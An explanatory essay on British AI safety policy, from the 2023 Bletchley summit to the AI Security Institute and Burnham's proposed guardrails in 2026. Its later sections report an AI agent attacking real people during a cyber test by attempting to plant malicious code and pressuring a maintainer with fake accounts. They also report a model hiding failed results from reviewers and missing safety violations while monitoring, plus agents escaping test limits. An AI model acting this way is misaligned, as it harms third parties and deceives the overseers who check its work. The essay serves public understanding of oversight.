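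1. Humanity could lose control of AI, but only "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", and some experts think it will never happen.
2. If it did happen, the consequences would be "incredibly serious".
3. Many of the biggest developers warn of the risk themselves, so leaders have a responsibility to act.
4. Those developers are the only people testing the models. They don't always know what their models could do, and they are competing to build the best ones fastest, so nobody should rely on "them marking their own homework".
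5. Only governments can properly assess risks to national security, so the state should learn to test models.
6. Britain should still "not rush to regulate", because it believes in innovation and because nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't yet fully understand.

The first two steps improve on the white paper, which had left existential risk to a central monitoring team. Sunak also thought the risk unlikely, but decided it called for action. He told people not to lose sleep over it, which is consistent with acting on it, because a risk can be too small for each person to worry about and still be worth a government's time.

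The developers' warnings are weaker evidence than he implied, because companies may gain from making their products sound powerful or from rules that only large firms can afford to follow. But warning that a product might kill everyone is an odd way to promote it, and Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely.

The last step is the weak one. While the government knows so little, it has good reason not to write into law exactly how safe a model must be or which tests it must pass. But ignorance is a poor reason not to make companies submit their models for testing, because the tests are how the government would learn what it needs to know. Such a law would have to say which models it covers, who gets access and what happens when a company refuses, but it would not have to define safety.

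The United States moved in this direction four days after Sunak spoke. President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to notify the government when training potentially dangerous models and to share safety test results before release, Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*.

There is a better defence of Sunak than the one he gave. In *Government*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill and Shepley (2023) argued that Britain would achieve little with stricter rules on AI development than other countries had, because developers could move abroad or fall behind. They allowed an exception if existential threats came closer. This is fair for limits on what companies may build, but a duty to let officials test a model is a much lighter burden. In October 2023 the government also had little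 capacity to run the tests, so one could argue for building the institution first and legislating soon afterwards. That would justify a delay, but Sunak set no date for ending it.

Without a law, companies could still decide whether to submit their models for testing, and testers could not have blocked a release if they had found something alarming. One expert, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, said Sunak distrusted letting companies assess themselves yet "seems content" to let it continue. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" for warning of threats to "our way of life" while declining to hurry regulation. Kyle became technology secretary the following summer and did not introduce an AI bill either.

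### What the summit produced

About 150 people met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, India and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Some Conservatives had opposed inviting China, but Sunak argued that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

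The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people deliberately misuse them or because people fail to keep them doing what they intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They counted some specialised systems as frontier AI, as well as general-purpose ones, and said that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. But they only encouraged those developers to be open about their plans, and they allowed each country to follow its own approach. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the declaration.

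Johnson had wanted principles for the whole world, including the governments whose censorship he was attacking. It was easier for governments to agree on a danger that none of them wanted, and Sunak got China to sign a text that lists human rights and privacy among many issues to be addressed but does not mention censorship or state surveillance.

On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. China was not part of the arrangement. The British government's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), names the participants but contains no penalty for refusing a test and no rule about what happens if a model does badly. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how the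 deal differed from the access he had announced in June, or whether governments would get the models' weights.

Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. Its first job was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. Johnson's speech had led to a one-off forum, whereas the institute had staff, £100 million and a purpose beyond the summit. Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American institute the same week.

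The countries also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it, with advice from a panel of experts from the participating countries. Sunak's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said these achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that several participants thought the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others suggested that developers should sometimes have to prove a model safe before releasing it, or that governments should start testing while a model was still in training. The participants left these ideas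 for later summits.

### Distant risks and present harms

Critics had complained for weeks that the summit focused on the wrong dangers. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which makes image generators, told a Royal Society event that ministers were concentrating on "a small basket of speculative risks" and neglecting everyday ones. Gina Neff, who ran a technology research centre at Cambridge, worried that a few firms would dictate terms to the whole economy. The Prospect trade union objected that the summit excluded unions although employers were already using AI in recruitment and discipline.

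At Bletchley, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that AI would widen inequality without immediate action. "This is not a risk; it's a reality," he said, as UN News reported in *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). Amba Kak, who heads the AI Now Institute, an American research group, told Perrigo that industry had captured the conversation. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said successive governments had used the Bletchley myth "to justify surveillance". Johnson had spoken about a similar subject in 2019, but it had almost disappeared from the government's own account of the risks.

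The government replied in the chair's summary that dealing with frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with dealing with existing ones, and ministers repeated this to Parliament a week later in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The two are logically compatible, but the critics were concerned about attention and money, which are limited. Four of the summit's five official objectives were about frontier safety and the fifth was about AI's benefits, so present harms had no objective of their own. The Declaration did cover bias, privacy and deceptive content, and Kak welcomed what looked to her like a late widening of the agenda.

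It is harder to show that the turn to frontier safety deprived people of any legal protection. In March, before the extinction statement and before the summit was announced, ministers had already decided against a new law on discrimination or unfair automated decisions. The government did not legislate on frontier AI either. It set up an institute, which Sunak had promised would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control.

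## "Security" in place of "safety": the institute renamed in 2025

Sunak's institute was called the AI Safety Institute for fifteen months. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and promised its work would not change. Late in 2026 its directors warned Andy Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, a danger the new name doesn't obviously cover.

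### From Paris to Munich

In January 2025 Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for it. Clifford had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, but the plan was mostly about growth. It called for more data centres, more computing power and more AI in public services.

A month later Paris hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with the harder questions of national security.

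Kyle spoke three days later at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he gave two main reasons for the new name: the public would expect such a body to study the most serious risks, and businesses would use AI only if they trusted it. "Security and innovation go hand in hand," he said. In Paris the American vice president, JD Vance, had dismissed hand-wringing about AI safety, so Kyle may also have wanted a name that the US administration would like better, though he didn't say so.

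The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The Institute would assess frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic, mainly about using the company's Claude assistant in public services. A separate government unit had negotiated it.

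Kyle also told the Institute to test models from any country, whether or not the public can download them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just surprised Western governments with a strong model. Britain would share the results with its allies but not with the public. Kyle assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

### What "security" leaves out

Security means protection against people who mean harm, while safety also covers accidents, social harms and models acting on their own. Suppose a pharmacy uses AI to fill prescriptions. A thief who tricks the system into releasing opioids is a security problem. If the system mixes up two patients' doses, gives women worse advice than men or hides its mistakes from the pharmacist, that is a safety problem. Passwords and police can help against the thief, but not with the other problems, which involve no attacker.

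The press release named chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which need a human wrongdoer. Kyle's speech was broader. He said the Institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control" and called losing control of advanced AI, especially AGI, "catastrophic". Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), he told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He was citing the international report that Yoshua Bengio had led since Bletchley.

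The renamed Institute still covered loss of control, but ministers had dropped social harms, or at least the promise to study them. Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always" had, and Ian Hogarth, by then the Institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. That may well describe how the staff spent their time, but it doesn't fit Sunak's 2023 promise that the Institute would also study bias and misinformation.

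Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department would handle bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they adopt. Neither gives the government a team of scientists with early access to frontier models.

He justified the split by arguing that scientists should not decide what counts as discrimination. This is partly reasonable, because deciding which differences are unfair is a political judgement. But measuring whether a model treats two groups differently is a technical job, much like measuring whether it can help somebody make a weapon.

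Kyle ended his Munich remarks with "freedom, openness, and opportunity", close to Johnson's wording at the United Nations. Free expression had been central to Johnson's speech, but Kyle said the Institute would not look into it.

### The Institute's work after the renaming

The Institute's publications mostly bear out Kyle's promise. It still describes itself as the largest government team for "AI safety and security research". Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of tests. According to MLex (2025), the Institute had tested more than 30 models and could get round the safeguards of every one, though this took 40 times longer than it had two years before. The models far surpassed people with doctorates in some areas of chemistry and biology. They were also getting better at evading human control, which is a risk even without criminal misuse.

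Some of AISI's research still concerned society more than crime. In June 2026 it released a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It also published a large study in the journal *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, a subject close to the misinformation that Sunak had mentioned.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the renaming on other grounds. She worried about the partnership with the defence laboratory because armed forces were starting to adopt frontier models that have security weaknesses. An adversary might, for instance, extract a model's sensitive training data. Khlaaf feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to such systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships.

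There is little sign that the Institute has flattered companies since then. In 2026 it published unfavourable findings about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But its access to models remained uneven. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the Institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three months later, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that neither company would submit its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

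On 12 October the government said that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers "and the US Government". The Institute had regained access within three weeks, and no British law had required developers to grant it. Khlaaf's concern about independence therefore still applies, although the problem has turned out to be access more than the content of the findings.

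### An attack that nobody ordered

On 28 July 2026 the Institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Testers had been giving AI agents a routine exercise in finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To see everything the models could do, they had connected the agents to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the test in 10 of 122 runs. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

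Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Alspach (2026) emphasised in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that nobody had told the model to deceive anyone.

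Under a strict definition, this was a safety failure rather than a security failure, because no person meant harm. The distinction would have made little difference to the maintainer, who would have needed the same defences against a criminal using the same code and fake accounts. The open internet connection was also a weakness in the Institute's own security.

The testers' setup explains how the model could reach a real project, but not why the model attacked one, since in most of the runs the agents didn't attack any.

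The Institute's researchers later recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, which suggests that its behaviour was not just an honest mistake. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advised testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to think that nothing around it is real.

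The Institute declared a "security incident", improved its test environments and stopped enabling internet access by default. It then investigated why the model had ignored its limits. Its staff would have had little reason to do so if they had understood "security" only as protection against hostile people.

### Narayan and the factory inspectors

By September, MPs were asking about similar incidents. The chair of the science committee questioned Narayan, the AI minister, about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan had already been asked in February how the government defined loss of control, and replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the Institute was researching it (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

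Narayan was much more forceful on 12 October at Imperial College London. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he said he wanted machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws to protect children had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and praised the Institute's "over a hundred exceptional technical experts".

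The comparison also weakens his argument, because the inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill and enforce an Act of Parliament, while the Institute still depends on the companies' consent.

Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, announced that ministers would extend two pilot projects that had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems. Officials would also plan for major incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments are used to, and study how organisations could report near misses.

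The government would also explore whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. This was a real change, because ministers were considering loss of control as part of a bill already before Parliament. But the bill mainly covers organisations that an attacker might target, such as hospitals, utilities and data centres. A hospital can protect its network against a rogue agent, but it can't correct the model behind it. Narayan asked the companies that can correct the model not to release a system if they "cannot adequately control the risks".

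### Burnham and AI that improves itself

In September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about Anthropic's refusal to submit a model. The prime minister acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 30 November he went further, telling the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a tipping point and that humans had to stay in control.

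Burnham had received a letter the day before from the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and he published it that afternoon. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned him about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement. The new system could then build an even better one, and so on.

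The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the letter at length. The directors told Burnham that Anthropic reported AI had led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. They also described the Institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers and, when checking transcripts, missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of cases. These failures matter because companies that let AI do more of the research will probably let it do more of the checking too. The directors feared that development would speed up while monitoring got weaker.

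They wrote in the letter that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could outpace oversight. Burnham was less cautious. In the transcript published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he adds his own comment between two quotations, saying that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes that claim to the letter.

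Salvaggio is sceptical of the whole idea. He notes that Anthropic commissioned a report from the independent evaluator METR, which attributed most of the recent acceleration in the company's progress to AI assistance, but that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to appear to be accelerating. People also still lead most of the research if AI leads a quarter of it.

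The directors' main worry, however, applies even if people are still involved. If AI does enough of the work, development could outpace the checks on it while humans are still nominally in charge. That makes it hard to say where the danger begins. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. An agreement to forbid or limit the process would have to answer that question.

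### Four guardrails and a compact

Burnham wanted governments to "draw a line in the sand". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for them to agree on:

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent verification: outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the laboratories.
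- AI for good: the technology serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The demand for control is hard to reconcile with the advice Burnham had just published. The directors had written that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If the demand is read strictly, no frontier model could meet it today. Downing Street asked companies only to be open and responsible and to use the Institute's expertise, though the lack of a method could be a reason to slow down until somebody finds one.

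Transparency and verification are more practical, because officials can check whether a company reported an incident or gave an expert access. Both remain voluntary in Britain.

Keeping powerful models away from bad actors is the part closest to "security" in the narrow sense, and there may be little time to do it. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Anyone can download these models, so a company that carefully vets its customers delays bad actors' access to similar cyber capabilities by a few months.

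An attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

The Budget had provided £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The new money is for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it is for the Institute. Downing Street did not say how much. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

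Burnham hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Institute was to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December 2026. Britain's leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and he admitted that the world couldn't wait that long to act.

Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, which are members of the G20. Independent verification would require much more of both countries than the Bletchley Declaration did, since it could mean letting outside experts into American and Chinese laboratories.
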